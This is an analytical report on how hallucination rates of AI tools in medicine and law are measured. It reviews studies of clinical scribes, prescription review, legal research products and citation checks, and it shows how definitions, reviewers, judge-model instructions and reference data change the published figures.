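*Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) compared seven general models with four medical ones. The median share of answers without a hallucination was 76.6% for the general models and 51.3% for the medical models.

Kim and colleagues used a Mann–Whitney test, which compares every general model with every medical one. The result was U = 27, meaning that the general model did better in 27 of the 28 pairs. If the two groups were equally good, a split at least this uneven in either direction would occur about 1.2% of the time, which matches the reported p-value. The effect size in the abstract implies only 23 of 28 pairs, so one of the published figures must be wrong.

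The questions came from Med-HALT, a benchmark with seven tasks. Three test reasoning, including one in which the model must notice that none of the answer options is right. The other four test memory of PubMed, a database of medical papers, including one in which the model must give the title of an article from its number. Kim and colleagues describe two scores. The first is the average number of points per question, with 1 point for a correct answer and −0.25 for a wrong one. A model that answers 76.6% of questions correctly would score 0.71, and one that answers 51.3% correctly would score 0.39.

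The second score uses UMLSBERT, an encoder for medical text, and averages the cosine similarities of the model's output to the correct answer and to the question. An output that mostly repeats the question can therefore score well. With similarities of 0.4 to the answer and 1.0 to the question, it would get 0.7. The score is also unreliable for PubMed links, since a wrong link may differ from the right one by a single digit. The headline percentages appear to be shares of correct answers, not similarities.

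The comparison doesn't show that medical training causes hallucinations. The medical models include PMC-LLaMA, MedAlpaca-13B and AlphaCare-13B, which are based on Meta's early Llama models. The general models include Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is much newer and probably far larger. Gemini was right 87.6% of the time, and over 97% when prompted to reason step by step. The memory tasks also favour large models and measure something clinicians rarely need.

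Kim and colleagues conclude that safety comes from reasoning ability and broad knowledge rather than narrow training. That may be true, but testing it would require comparing each medical model with the general model it was built from. A safer conclusion is that buyers shouldn't assume a model hallucinates less just because it is sold as medical.

A newer study compares systems that are closer in age. TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments* describes the study, published in *Nature Medicine*, in which GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 outperformed two clinical tools, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, on several medical benchmarks. heise online's *Medicine* reports that physicians' ratings showed no statistically significant differences in safety. The study doesn't show which kind of system hallucinates less, because benchmark scores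 and safety ratings aren't hallucination rates.

Kim and colleagues also surveyed clinicians. The paper reports 70 respondents, while the study's project page reports 75 and dates the survey to September to December 2024. Of those who answered, 91.8% had encountered a medical hallucination and 84.7% thought hallucinations could harm patients. Neither percentage is possible with exactly 70 answers, so some people may have skipped questions. The survey is good evidence that clinicians encounter hallucinations, but it can't be used to estimate how often models produce them. Even if a system hallucinates in only 1% of its answers, someone who reads 250 of them has a 92% chance of seeing at least one hallucination.

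### Similar models on stroke reports

*Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models* offers a fairer test of medical pretraining, because the four models whose summaries radiologists checked were similar in size, with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Researchers at the Charité hospital in Berlin fine-tuned seven models on the same 1,900 reports of clot removal and tested them on 100 others. Radiologists then checked summaries from the four models with the best automatic scores. They found hallucinations in 25 of 100 summaries from BioMistral-7B, a biomedical model built on an earlier version of Mistral-7B, and in 23 from Mistral-7B itself. The two other general models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, hallucinated in 25 and 23 summaries respectively.

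Biomedical pretraining therefore made no visible difference, but the test was too small to rule out a moderate one. If the two sets of summaries are treated as separate samples, the 95% interval for BioMistral's rate minus Mistral's runs from about −10 to +14 percentage points. The other biomedical model, OpenBioLLM-8B, did much worse on the automatic scores, so the radiologists didn't check its summaries. The study doesn't show whether fine-tuning on stroke reports helped, because every model it tested had that training.

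The automatic scores did not reflect differences that mattered to the radiologists. Most models had a BERTScore of 0.81 or 0.82. Yet when the models gave the number of times the surgeon had passed a catheter through the vessel, Mistral-7B was fully correct 76% of the time and Gemma-2-9B 41%. Similarity scores also handle many of the hallucinations badly. Across the four models, 51 hallucinations gave the wrong side and 35 gave the wrong vessel, and such errors may change only a word or two.

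The rates of 23–25% may be too low by the definition used here. Gemma-2-9B stated the number of catheter passes in 56 summaries, and 33 of those numbers were not fully correct, but the radiologists counted only two hallucinations about passes. Some of the 33 may have been impossible to check, but if all were false, at least 33 rather than 23 of Gemma's 100 summaries contained a hallucination.

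## Expert audits of medical and legal tools

Expert audits estimate how often a product makes errors when lawyers or doctors use it, whereas controlled comparisons measure how a type of training affects a model. In an audit, specialists read the product's outputs and label the errors. Ideally, a second specialist labels some of the same outputs without seeing the first set of labels, which shows how much the result depends on who did the labelling.

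### Legal research tools

In *Hallucination-Free?* (2025), Magesh, Surani and colleagues audited three products that answer legal questions using documents from their publishers' databases: Lexis+ AI, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Thomson Reuters' Ask Practical Law AI. The vendors had advertised that retrieval avoids hallucinations. The researchers, from Stanford and Yale, declared no conflicts of interest, though one advises several companies that work on language models.

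The researchers preregistered 202 questions, filing them with a public registry before the test so that they could not later select the ones that made the tools fail. Eighty were general research questions, including some from bar exams, and 70 were about law that varies between courts or had recently changed. Another 30 asked for simple facts about cases, and 22 contained a false premise. The researchers ran the questions through the tools between March and May 2024.

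Reviewers marked an answer as incorrect if it contained any false information. If it was correct, they checked its citations. For example, a correct answer that the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage is grounded if it cites *Obergefell v. Hodges*, the case that established this right. It is misgrounded if it cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning. Magesh and colleagues count both incorrect and misgrounded answers as hallucinations. They count refusals and correct answers without citations as incomplete.

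This definition covers errors that a search for invented cases would miss. When the researchers asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Luther A. Wilgarten, a fictional judge, it named a real case with a real citation, but somebody else wrote the opinion.

The table shows the results for the three products, with Wilson intervals for 202 questions. The last column excludes incomplete answers.

| Product | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | 95% interval | Hallucinated, among complete answers |
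|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 12–23% | 21% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 19% | 62% | about 18% | 13–24% | about half |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 27–40% | 44% |

GPT-4 hallucinated on 43% of the same questions (interval 36–50%). It had to answer from memory and was instructed not to hedge unless absolutely necessary, which probably raised its rate. The 43% is therefore not an estimate of how a general chatbot with a search tool would have done.

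Ask Practical Law AI looks about as safe as Lexis+ AI in the fourth column only because it so often gave no usable answer. It searches a limited collection of practice guides rather than the full body of case law. Magesh and colleagues found that when Ask Practical Law AI and Westlaw did answer, their answers were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's.

Answer length also affects the comparison, because an answer with even one error counts as a hallucination. Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words and Lexis's 219. If Lexis had written 350 words with the same density of errors, and the errors were independent, its hallucination rate would have been about 26%. Length could therefore explain roughly half of the gap between the two products' rates.

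The products also failed in different ways. Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of the hallucinated answers from Lexis and 20% of those from Westlaw. Reasoning errors were involved in 61% of Westlaw's hallucinated answers, and several times it reported the opposite of what a court had decided. In 38% of Lexis's hallucinated answers, the cited source didn't apply, for instance because a later case had overruled it.

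How reliable are the labels? One of three reviewers read each answer, and a fourth then relabelled a random 48 of the 808 without seeing the original labels. They agreed on 85.4% of the 48. Some agreement would occur by chance, so researchers often report Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

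The reviewers' kappa was 0.77, which implies a chance agreement of about 37%. That kappa is good for such complicated answers, but the reviewers still disagreed on about one answer in seven, and only one reviewer read each of the other 760 answers.

The audit is good evidence that retrieval had not eliminated hallucinations in 2024. It doesn't show how often lawyers encountered them, because Magesh and colleagues deliberately chose difficult questions. They say their figures are not an unbiased estimate for ordinary use, and only the vendors know what lawyers ask.

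The figures are also out of date. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) points out that the audit covers neither Lexis's Protégé, released in January 2025, nor Westlaw's CoCounsel, released that August. Thomson Reuters said in 2024 that its internal tests had found a lower rate than the audit, but LLRX quotes a legal blog's objection that the vendors never published such data. The newer results on legal citations described earlier can't fill this gap because they come from AI agents that check briefs.

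### When the cited law doesn't support the claim

Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026) argue in *Position* that evaluators should treat legal hallucination as a failure of "legal warrant". A claim has warrant if the law it relies on exists, supports the claim, applies to the situation, is current and has the status the answer gives it. For example, an answer that cites a real dissenting opinion as binding law fails the last condition.

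The main example is a person who has lost a federal case against the Department of Veterans Affairs and asks whether they have 30 days to appeal. A "yes" answer could cite a real rule that gives 30 days to appeal, but another part of that rule gives 60 days when a federal agency is a party. Most automatic checks would pass the answer because the cited rule exists, is on topic, and contains the same number.

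Adopting this view would change how auditors count:

- The unit would be a consequential claim, one whose truth could affect what the user does, such as a claim about a deadline. A wrong date in a background remark might not count, although it would make a whole answer incorrect for Magesh and colleagues.
- Each claim would need a record of the court, the date and the user's circumstances. The same sentence can be right for one user and wrong for another, or become wrong when the law changes.
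- Reviewers would choose between seven labels, including partial support and unsettled law, instead of two.
- A separate score would cover whether the system should have answered, asked for missing facts or declined. A tool that refuses everything would have no unsupported claims but would fail on this score.

The hallucination rate depends on which labels an auditor counts as hallucinations. Suppose that out of 100 claims, the law fully supports 70, partly supports 15 and doesn't support 10, and the other 5 concern unsettled questions. The rate is 10% if only unsupported claims count and 25% if partly supported ones count too. An auditor should therefore publish the count for every label.

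The proposal partly overlaps with earlier work. Magesh and colleagues would already call the 30-day answer incorrect, and they count citations to cases that were overruled or come from the wrong jurisdiction as misgrounded. Counting by claim is the more useful change, because a long answer would no longer look bad just for being long.

So far there is little evidence on how much the rates would change. Taranukhin and Shwartz tried their labels on 42 pairs of claims and sources from 18 answers they wrote themselves. This shows that people can apply the labels, but it doesn't measure how often real systems fail. They estimate that a first benchmark of 250 questions would take 125 to 250 hours of expert work. They also propose a fair test of their idea, which is to check whether the new labels change how systems rank on high-risk claims.

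### Clinical notes

Asgari and colleagues found hallucinations in 1.47% of sentences. Their audit has many more labels than the legal one but far fewer independent cases. They ran 18 experiments, each producing notes from 25 transcripts of primary care consultations, for a total of 450 notes. Most were mock consultations that they reused from one experiment to the next. They paid 50 doctors £5 per note. Two doctors compared each sentence with the transcript, and a senior clinician settled disagreements. The paper doesn't report how often the two doctors agreed. Asgari and colleagues all work for the vendor Tortus AI and report no outside funding.

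Treating the 12,999 sentences as independent gives a 95% interval of 1.3% to 1.7%, which is too narrow because a consultation that is hard to summarise can cause errors in every experiment that uses it.

The 1.47% also combines results from 18 experiments on different systems. A version that extracted a list of facts before writing the note produced 54 hallucinations in 25 notes, more than a quarter of the study's 191, while one of the best versions produced three. In another experiment, clinicians wrote the notes, and one began with a deliberately bad note to test whether a model could repair it. A hospital considering the product would need the rate for the version it would use.

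Small counts make it hard to say which version is best. Asgari and colleagues report that a new prompt reduced major hallucinations by 75%, but that was from four to one. If the two prompts were equally good, five errors would split at least that unevenly 38% of the time. The same change reduced major omissions from 24 to 10, which is more convincing.

An error was major if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment. Of the 191 hallucinations, 84 (44%) were major, compared with 286 of the 1,712 omissions (17%). A hallucination was more likely to be major than an omission, but there were more than three times as many major omissions. The published rates, 1.47% for hallucinations and 3.45% for omissions, understate how much more common omissions were, because the first is a share of the sentences in the notes and the second is a share of the much more numerous sentences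 in the transcripts. Each note had an average of 0.4 hallucinations and 3.8 omissions.

Counting per note also brings the result of the 450-note audit closer to that of *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, which had GPT-4 summarise 100 randomly chosen visits to a San Francisco emergency department. Hallucinations appeared in 42% of the summaries (Wilson interval 33–52%), almost 30 times the 1.47% of sentences in the 450-note audit. Most of this apparent gap may come from the choice of unit. The 191 hallucinated sentences in the 450 notes could affect up to 42% of the notes if no note had more than one, though the real share was probably lower, since some notes must have had several.

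The errors in the emergency summaries were mostly mild. They averaged 0.57 on a scale of potential harm from 0 to 7, and only three scored 4 or higher, the level at which permanent harm becomes possible. Few studies assess harm. Khoruzhaya and colleagues note that of 30 studies in a review of medical summarisation, one analysed risks to patients and two tested a model on data from outside the institutions that developed it.

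Audits are easier to interpret if reviewers also read notes written by people. When reviewers did this for Palm and colleagues (2025), they marked hallucinations in 31% of AI notes and 20% of physicians' notes. Reporting only the 31% would exaggerate the harm from switching to AI. Some of the "hallucinations" in physicians' notes may be true details that the physician knew from elsewhere. In the experiment by Asgari and colleagues, by contrast, clinicians' notes had slightly more hallucinations than the AI's but fewer omissions.

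Splitting errors into categories can also make the hallucination rate look lower than it is. TechTarget describes a ten-week pilot at Stanford in which 11 hospital physicians received nightly summaries drafted with Gemini 2.5 Pro. epocrates, apparently reporting on the same pilot, gives 2% for made-up content, 20% for factual mistakes and 25% for missing information. This report's definition of hallucination includes factual mistakes, so the relevant figure is at least 20%, not 2%.

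### Prescriptions and package inserts

An audit can also measure whether a change to a system helps. Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review*, tested Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model, on 213 prescriptions from a Chinese teaching hospital. The prescriptions were a random 0.1% sample of those eligible from October and November 2025. The model checked them for problems such as a wrong dose or a drug that didn't fit the diagnosis.

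The model reviewed every prescription twice, once from its training alone and once with information from the drugs' package inserts. Software looked up each insert by drug code, which avoids the risk of a semantic similarity search returning the insert for a similar drug. Two senior pharmacists then checked the reviews for statements that contradicted the insert or established guidance, and a deputy chief pharmacist settled disagreements. The two pharmacists' agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.86 for the reviews without inserts and 0.81 for the reviews with them.

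The version without the inserts hallucinated on 42 prescriptions (19.7%, interval 15–26%), and the version with them hallucinated on 10 (4.7%, interval 3–8%). The comparison is strong because both versions reviewed the same prescriptions. In 33 cases only the version without inserts hallucinated, and in one case only the version with them did.

The inserts reduced hallucinations about doses and about what a drug is for from 26 to 2, but reduced invented drug interactions only from 16 to 8. Most of the remaining errors came from complex prescriptions with several drugs, where the model may have been making its own inferences from several inserts at once.

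Two features of the audit probably lowered the 4.7% figure. The pharmacists judged the output partly against the same inserts that the model had received, so copying an outdated insert would probably count as correct. They also checked only the problems that the model reported, so if it approved a prescription for an invented reason, the hallucination didn't count. Liu, Ding and colleagues acknowledge that this probably makes their rates too low.

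### The 12% rate for a hospital records tool

Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) describes a preprint by Bodanki and colleagues in which a detector, rather than experts, checked summaries written by a tool from Epic, a large vendor of electronic health records. The tool wrote 706 summaries for patients in a seven-hospital system. The detector divided them into small units of content and flagged 11.79% of the 40,452 units it checked.

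The headline is misleading because 12% is the share of units that the detector flagged, not the share of summaries with hallucinations. At about 60 units per summary, the average summary had about seven flagged units. The article's claim that nearly one in eight facts was fabricated is also too strong, because the detector can be wrong.

The researchers developed the detector on 30 summaries and compared it with physicians' judgements on five others. Its labels matched theirs on 286 of 295 units, or 97%. If it were wrong on 3% of all units, the true rate would be between about 9% and 15%, depending on whether its errors were mostly false alarms or mostly misses. But five summaries are too few to rely on, because a single unusual one could noticeably change the agreement. Overall agreement also doesn't measure the detector's sensitivity or specificity.

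The study also found that when the tool summarised the same case again, only 38% of 385 pairs of summaries had the same meaning. An audit that reads one summary per patient therefore measures the average over many possible summaries, and the physician may see a different summary from the one audited. The tool used only 5.8% of the available notes on average, so important omissions are also likely.

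### Errors that reviewers miss

All of these rates are too low if the reviewers overlook hallucinations. High agreement doesn't rule this out, because two reviewers can miss the same error. In the prescription study, two supervising pharmacists and a deputy chief first judged 62 of the 213 prescriptions inappropriate. They later rechecked the prescriptions they had approved but the model or a junior pharmacist had flagged, and found three more. They didn't recheck the rest, so there may have been others. These were errors by prescribers, not hallucinations, but experts who read AI output can miss errors in the same way.

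If two reviewers work independently and keep separate lists, an auditor can estimate how many errors both missed. Suppose one finds 40 hallucinations, the other finds 30, and 24 are on both lists. The second reviewer found 24 of the first reviewer's 40, or 60%. If the second reviewer's 30 are also 60% of all the hallucinations, there are 50 in total. The reviewers found 46 between them, so the estimate is that they missed four. They probably missed more than that, because subtle errors are hard for everyone to spot. Audits with two reviewers per output could report this estimate with almost no extra work.

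People who use a tool in their daily work seem to miss more errors than auditors do. *How NYU Langone is combating 'automation bias'* (Becker's Hospital Review) describes a pilot on 100 hospital admissions. Junior doctors edited AI-written summaries less than physician-written ones, yet senior doctors who reviewed the summaries found more inaccuracies in the AI-written ones. In the prescription study, junior pharmacists accepted 5 of the model's 15 false alarms. A hospital that counts only the errors its staff report will therefore underestimate the error rate.

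### Counts of court filings

Collections of court filings with false citations have a more extreme form of the same problem. The researchers who built the legal citation benchmark found more than 1,000 such filings. That shows false citations are common enough to matter, but it doesn't give a rate, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers and other litigants have prepared with AI. A thousand bad filings would be 1% of 100,000 but only 0.01% of ten million.

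The count of bad filings is incomplete because it includes only those that a judge, an opponent or a researcher noticed. It also depends on how carefully people check their drafts. For example, if a model invents a citation in 10% of drafts and lawyers catch 95% of these before filing, 0.5% of filings contain one. If lawyers catch only 80%, the share quadruples to 2%, even though the model hasn't changed.

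Counts of invented cases also leave out subtler errors. In *United States v. Farris*, decided in April 2026, a federal appeals court criticised a lawyer over briefs prepared with Westlaw's CoCounsel. According to LLRX, the briefs cited real authorities but contained false quotations and misleading arguments. The case is evidence that a newer legal product can still contribute to such errors, and auditors could use it to design test questions, but it can't show how often CoCounsel makes them.

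## Experiments that change how hallucinations are counted

Published hallucination rates depend on definitions and reviewers as well as on the models. To isolate the effect of measurement, several recent studies keep the outputs the same and change how hallucinations are counted, by varying the definition, the reviewers or detector, their instructions, the threshold or the reference data. Any change in the rate must then come from the measurement. In four of these experiments, the rate changed more than threefold.

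### A census of three AI scribes

An AI scribe listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, put 142 consultations through three commercial scribes and collected 565 notes. The consultations were 57 British ones with actors as patients, 45 simulated American ones and 40 scripts that the researchers wrote themselves. They counted errors in three steps:

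1. Claude Opus 5 searched every note twelve times, eleven times for one known type of error and once for anything else. It proposed 13,678 candidate errors.
2. The same model rated how important each candidate was. This removed 7,780 and left 5,898.
3. An "adversarial panel" of two models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5, read each remaining candidate alongside the full note and transcript. Their instructions were to refute it if they defensibly could. When they disagreed, GPT-5.4 decided.

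The panel verified 618 candidates, and 177 of the 565 notes (31.3%, 95% interval 27.0% to 35.6%) contained at least one. In one recording the patient's name was inaudible, and the note called the patient "Gemzar", a chemotherapy drug. Two of the scribes reported physical examinations in notes of telephone calls.

The 31.3% includes errors that are not hallucinations as defined here. Of the 618 findings, 143 were omissions and 46 were irrelevant or misplaced text. Omissions affected 15.4% of notes, so the share of notes with a false or unsupported statement is between about 16% and 31%, or slightly lower if some notes' only errors were irrelevant or misplaced text.

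The figure also depends on the mix of consultations. The panel found errors in 43% of notes from the British recordings but 17% of notes from the researchers' own scripts. Without the scripts, the rate would be 37%. On the other hand, the scribes had no patient records, which probably led them to invent more names and dates than they would in a hospital. Leaving out invented identities and dates lowers the rate to 24.8%.

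Two clinicians, one an author of the study and the other independent, checked samples of the panel's work without knowing its verdicts. The author upheld 20 of 21 verified findings, and the independent clinician upheld 12 of 12. Both samples also included candidates that the panel had rated as important but had not accepted as verified. The clinicians judged all 13 of these genuine.

These checks are good evidence that most of the verified findings are real errors, but they also suggest that the panel rejected many real ones. It rejected 1,697 candidates that it had rated as important. The clinicians accepted all 13 of the rejected candidates they checked, which is compatible with a true rate as low as 77%. Even that rate would mean about 1,300 real errors among the 1,697, more than twice the 618 in the published count. However, 13 is a small sample, and four of the items came from only three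 consultations. The clinicians may also have tended to accept whatever they were shown, since they rejected only one item in 46.

The physician author was less critical of the panel in a separate check of ten refused omissions, which weren't limited to ones the panel had rated as important. The author judged eight of them and agreed with the panel's refusal each time.

### One set of candidates, two instructions

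To measure how much the count depended on the panel, Fox and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 re-review the 1,295 candidates from 115 of the notes under a more lenient instruction. Under the strict instruction, reviewers had to refute a candidate if they were uncertain, or if it was a paraphrase, a justified clinical inference or clinically immaterial. Under the lenient one, they had to keep a candidate if a reasonable reviewer would want it corrected before the note was filed, even if it was minor or arguable. The model, the evidence and the settings stayed the same. The researchers had also saved each panel member's verdicts, so they could compare four ways of reviewing the same candidates.

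| Reviewer | Instruction | Candidates verified | Notes with at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 alone | Strict | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5 alone | Strict | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Full panel | Strict | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 alone | Lenient | 79.0% | 96.5% |

Changing the instruction raised the share of candidates that Claude Opus 5 verified from 9.3% to 79.0%. The model changed its verdict on 902 candidates, always from refuted to verified. The rate per note rose by a smaller factor because it can't exceed 100%.

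Changing the model mattered less, but it still doubled the rate per note. With GPT-5.5 alone, the researchers' main finding would probably have been that more than half of notes contain an error. Adding GPT-5.5 and a tiebreaker to Claude Opus 5 made almost no difference, partly because the tiebreaker agreed with Claude on 531 of the 812 disagreements in the full census.

The two instructions differ in several ways, including how certain the reviewer must be and whether minor faults count, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects. Some of the increase comes from errors that aren't hallucinations, such as correct facts placed under the wrong heading. The share of candidates verified for text under the wrong heading rose from 4% to 88%. But the instruction had a large effect on every type of error with enough candidates to measure. Among these types, the lowest rate under the lenient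 instruction was 63%, about twice the highest rate under the strict one, 31%.

The 79.0% may be somewhat inflated because Claude Opus 5 had proposed the candidates itself. Under the strict instruction, Claude Opus 5 judged them more strictly than GPT-5.5 did, so it doesn't always favour its own proposals, but nobody tested GPT-5.5 with the lenient instruction. The experiment also reviewed only errors that the search had already found, so a different search could raise or lower the count.

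The instruction also affected how the products compared. Under the strict instruction, the share of candidates verified was 4.5 times as high for the worst scribe as for the best. Under the lenient one, it was only 1.2 times as high, and the order of the two worse scribes reversed.

Agreement between two studies is therefore weak evidence that either rate is right. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026) had physicians review 356 AI drafts of their own notes. The physicians reported omissions in 18% of the drafts, close to the 15.4% in the scribe census. But the two rates could easily be similar by chance, because the physicians judged drafts about their own consultations using a survey form, while the panel did not count an omission if the missing fact appeared anywhere else in the note.

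### Accepting reasonable inference

In *Beyond Literal Summarization*, Vachhani, Shrisvastava and colleagues (2026) changed what counts as support for a claim. They work for Augnito, which sells clinical documentation software. A language model wrote notes from 100 consultation transcripts, and a judge model compared the claims in each note with the transcript.

The first version of the judge flagged anything that nobody had explicitly said. The second version also accepted paraphrases, standard summary phrases and any inference a trained clinician would reasonably make. The mean hallucination rate fell from 35.2% to 9.1%, close to the 10.4% human annotators found.

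Accepting inferences may not explain the whole drop, because the second judge could also consult a medical knowledge base and look for support in every section of the fact list, not just the matching one. Many of the first judge's flags were mistakes under almost any definition. It flagged "nausea without emesis" because the patient had said "vomiting", and lisinopril because the transcript used the brand name Zestril. The paper doesn't give separate counts for these mistakes and for flags on real inferences, such as a diagnosis of acid reflux when the doctor never named it.

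Some inferences the second judge accepted are debatable. In the paper's main example, the note suggests referring the patient to a specialist if symptoms persist. The doctor never mentioned a referral, but the judge accepted the suggestion because it follows clinical guidelines. It may be good advice, but a later reader would wrongly think the doctor had planned the referral. The judge also accepted "Alert, in no acute distress", which reads like something the doctor observed.

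The same note contains details that look like hallucinations even under the more generous definition. It gives the patient's age as 54 and records a "15 pack-year" smoking history. The printed transcript doesn't include his age, and he says only that he smoked for about fifteen years, which equals 15 pack-years only if he smoked a pack a day. Neither detail is in the paper's list of disputed claims. The paper's two examples of genuine hallucinations, a family history of colorectal cancer and an allergy to sulfonamides, don't appear in the printed note, so they are poor evidence for the paper's claim that the second judge is no more permissive towards real fabrications.

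The similarity between 9.1% and 10.4% is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the paper doesn't report how often the judge and the annotators agreed on individual claims.

### Two detectors and several judges

Bergman and colleagues (2026), who all work for the vendor of the AI scribe they tested, compared the scribe's notes with clinicians' notes on 385 consultations in five countries. According to Fox and colleagues, an automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of the AI notes, while clinicians who read the same notes without its help found errors in 6.2%. The clinicians may have missed errors, the automated reviewer may have raised false alarms, or both may have happened.

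How clinicians take part seems to matter a lot. In this study they found few errors when reading unaided, while in the scribe census they accepted nearly every error that somebody pointed out to them. The two results aren't directly comparable because the products and notes differed, but missed errors and a tendency to accept flags could explain both. Clinicians don't always accept flags, however. In another study by Bergman's group, ten clinicians judged whether flagged errors were genuine, and their agreement was only 0.24 on a kappa-like scale.

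Judge models can disagree even more. In *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs Do Not Guarantee Generalizable Results*, Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2025) had three small models assess the same chatbot answers to mental health questions. The average kappa between judges was 0.118. This figure is for labels such as whether an answer advised seeing a doctor, not for hallucinations, but the number of hallucinations found also depended on the judge. For one label, Llama and OLMo agreed on 97.6% of answers, yet their kappa was 0.000 because both almost always answered "no" and they didn't agree on which answers deserved a "yes".

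Different judges even led to opposite conclusions. The researchers compared answers to questions written with more or less attention to detail. The less detailed style appeared to lead to more advice to see a doctor when OLMo judged the answers, but to less when Qwen did. Both results were statistically significant, which is possible because a significance test accounts only for chance variation between answers, not for a judge's consistent errors.

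Liu, Qiu and colleagues recommend using several judges and publishing how well they agree. That is sensible, but it wouldn't have revealed the biggest effect in the scribe census, because judges that follow the same strict instruction can agree and still reject most of what a clinician would want corrected. Larger models also seem to agree better. The two main panel members in the census had a kappa of 0.44.

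### A citation database with gaps

Reference data can distort a hallucination rate even when the definition is simple. Ovcharov (2026), in *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle*, asked four models 100 questions each about Ukrainian law and checked whether the articles of law they cited exist. The check used a database built from court decisions, so an article counted as existing only if one of those decisions cited it. Ovcharov had a sparse version of the database, with about 467,000 citation records, and a dense version, built about ten weeks later, with 331 million.

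The table shows the results for the same 400 answers. The last two columns give the average share of an answer's citations that the database didn't contain, leaving out answers without citations.

| Model | Citations | Missing from sparse | Missing from dense | Average, sparse | Average, dense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 483 | 129 | 1 | 14.5% | 0.3% |
| Mistral Pixtral Large | 424 | 90 | 1 | 17.7% | 0.2% |
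| Amazon Nova Pro | 386 | 87 | 1 | 17.8% | 0.1% |
| Amazon Nova Lite | 361 | 80 | 1 | 20.9% | 1.1% |

With the sparse database, 15–21% of citations seemed to be false, compared with 0.1–1.1% with the dense one. An earlier version of Ovcharov's paper, which also included a fifth system, LEX Chat, had reported 13–21% from the sparse database. That range looked plausible partly because it was close to the rates Magesh and colleagues had found for American legal tools.

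The sparse database wrongly flagged real citations. Ovcharov used a separate register of legislation to check 54 of the flagged citations, and all 54 were real. Those 54 citations came from LEX Chat, which isn't among the four systems in the table. But the table supports the same conclusion, since the sparse database lacked 386 of the four systems' citations and the dense one lacked only four.

A simple formula explains most of the gap. If a court record has a probability *p* of being in the database, an article that courts have cited *k* times is present with probability

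1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

With 0.15% of the records, an article cited 1,000 times has a 78% chance of being included, and one cited 100 times has a 14% chance. Checking citations against the sparse database therefore mostly measured how often courts cite an article. Using the formula for these chances, Ovcharov predicted the four models' scores on the sparse database to within about two percentage points on average, without using any data on the models' accuracy.

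The models could not be ranked reliably with either database. Ovcharov resampled the 100 questions 5,000 times, and none of the six pairs of models differed significantly with either one. The table shows why for the dense database, where each model had exactly one missing citation. Nova Lite comes last only because its missing citation was apparently the only citation in that answer, so the answer scored zero. Nova Pro's missing citation was one of at least eight citations in its answer, so it barely lowered the average.

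On the sparse database, the models' ranking depends on the averaging method. Haiku has the lowest share of missing citations when the share is averaged across answers, but the highest when all of a model's citations are pooled, at 27% compared with 21–23% for the others. Its missing citations were probably concentrated in answers that cited many articles.

The dense database is much better at finding invented articles, but it isn't perfect. Two of the four articles it flagged were invented, since their numbers were beyond the end of the code. The third was real, but no court decision in the collection cited it. The fourth, article 261 of the Labour Code, may have been repealed, but Ovcharov couldn't confirm this. The database also contains some articles that don't exist, because the software that extracted them from court decisions sometimes misread the text, so the true share of invented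 articles could be slightly higher.

Checking citations against even a perfect list of articles would miss the errors that matter most to lawyers. These are the failures of legal warrant that Taranukhin and Shwartz describe, such as citing a real article that is irrelevant or has been repealed. A repealed article can remain in the database because old judgments cite it. Ovcharov defines scores for relevance and for being in force but hasn't calculated either. The 0.1–1.1% figure is therefore the rate of citations to articles that apparently don't exist, and the hallucination rate of the answers could be much higher.

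### The dispute over a correct standard

Researchers draw three conclusions from results like these. Vachhani and colleagues think one standard is correct and stricter ones produce false alarms. Bergman and colleagues report a range between the rates from two detectors instead of a single rate. Fox and colleagues hold that no standard is more correct than the others, and that a rate is meaningful only alongside the full method used to measure it.

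A single correct standard is easiest to defend where an independent source can settle the question. The legislation register showed that the sparse citation database was wrong, so there is no reason to treat the 15–21% rate from that database as one valid estimate among several. A judge that fails to recognise Zestril as lisinopril is also wrong. Correcting these detector errors brings the rate closer to the truth under any sensible definition of hallucination.

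It is weaker for questions of judgement, such as whether a note may include a referral that the doctor never mentioned. A doctor who wants help with drafting might welcome the suggestion, but a court or another hospital would need to know what the doctor decided. Under the definition used here, the referral is unsupported if the note is meant to record the consultation. Accepting inference also doesn't guarantee a low rate. The strict instruction in the scribe census already allowed justified inference and paraphrase, and the panel still found errors in nearly a third of notes.

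Reporting the range between two detectors' figures is more honest than picking the best-looking figure, but the true rate may fall outside that range. The lower figure is a minimum only if that detector's false alarms don't outnumber the errors it misses, and the higher figure is a maximum only if that detector's misses don't outnumber its false alarms. If both detectors miss the same errors, the true rate could be above both figures.

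The range also depends on which detectors a researcher picks. In the scribe experiment, the two models with the strict instruction give a range of 28–55%, and adding the lenient instruction widens it to 28–97%. For the citations, a range of 0.1–21% would only hide how much better one database was than the other. The correction formulas described earlier can't narrow such ranges without trusted labels, and people disagree about the labels when they dispute the definition.

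Publishing the instrument is the most useful of the three proposals, because it lets other people find mistakes and apply the same test to other products. Fox and colleagues released their prompts, model versions and verdicts, and estimate that the search and review cost about $530, or less than a dollar per note. They didn't release the scribes' notes or name the products, so outsiders can repeat the method but can't recheck the 31.3% figure.

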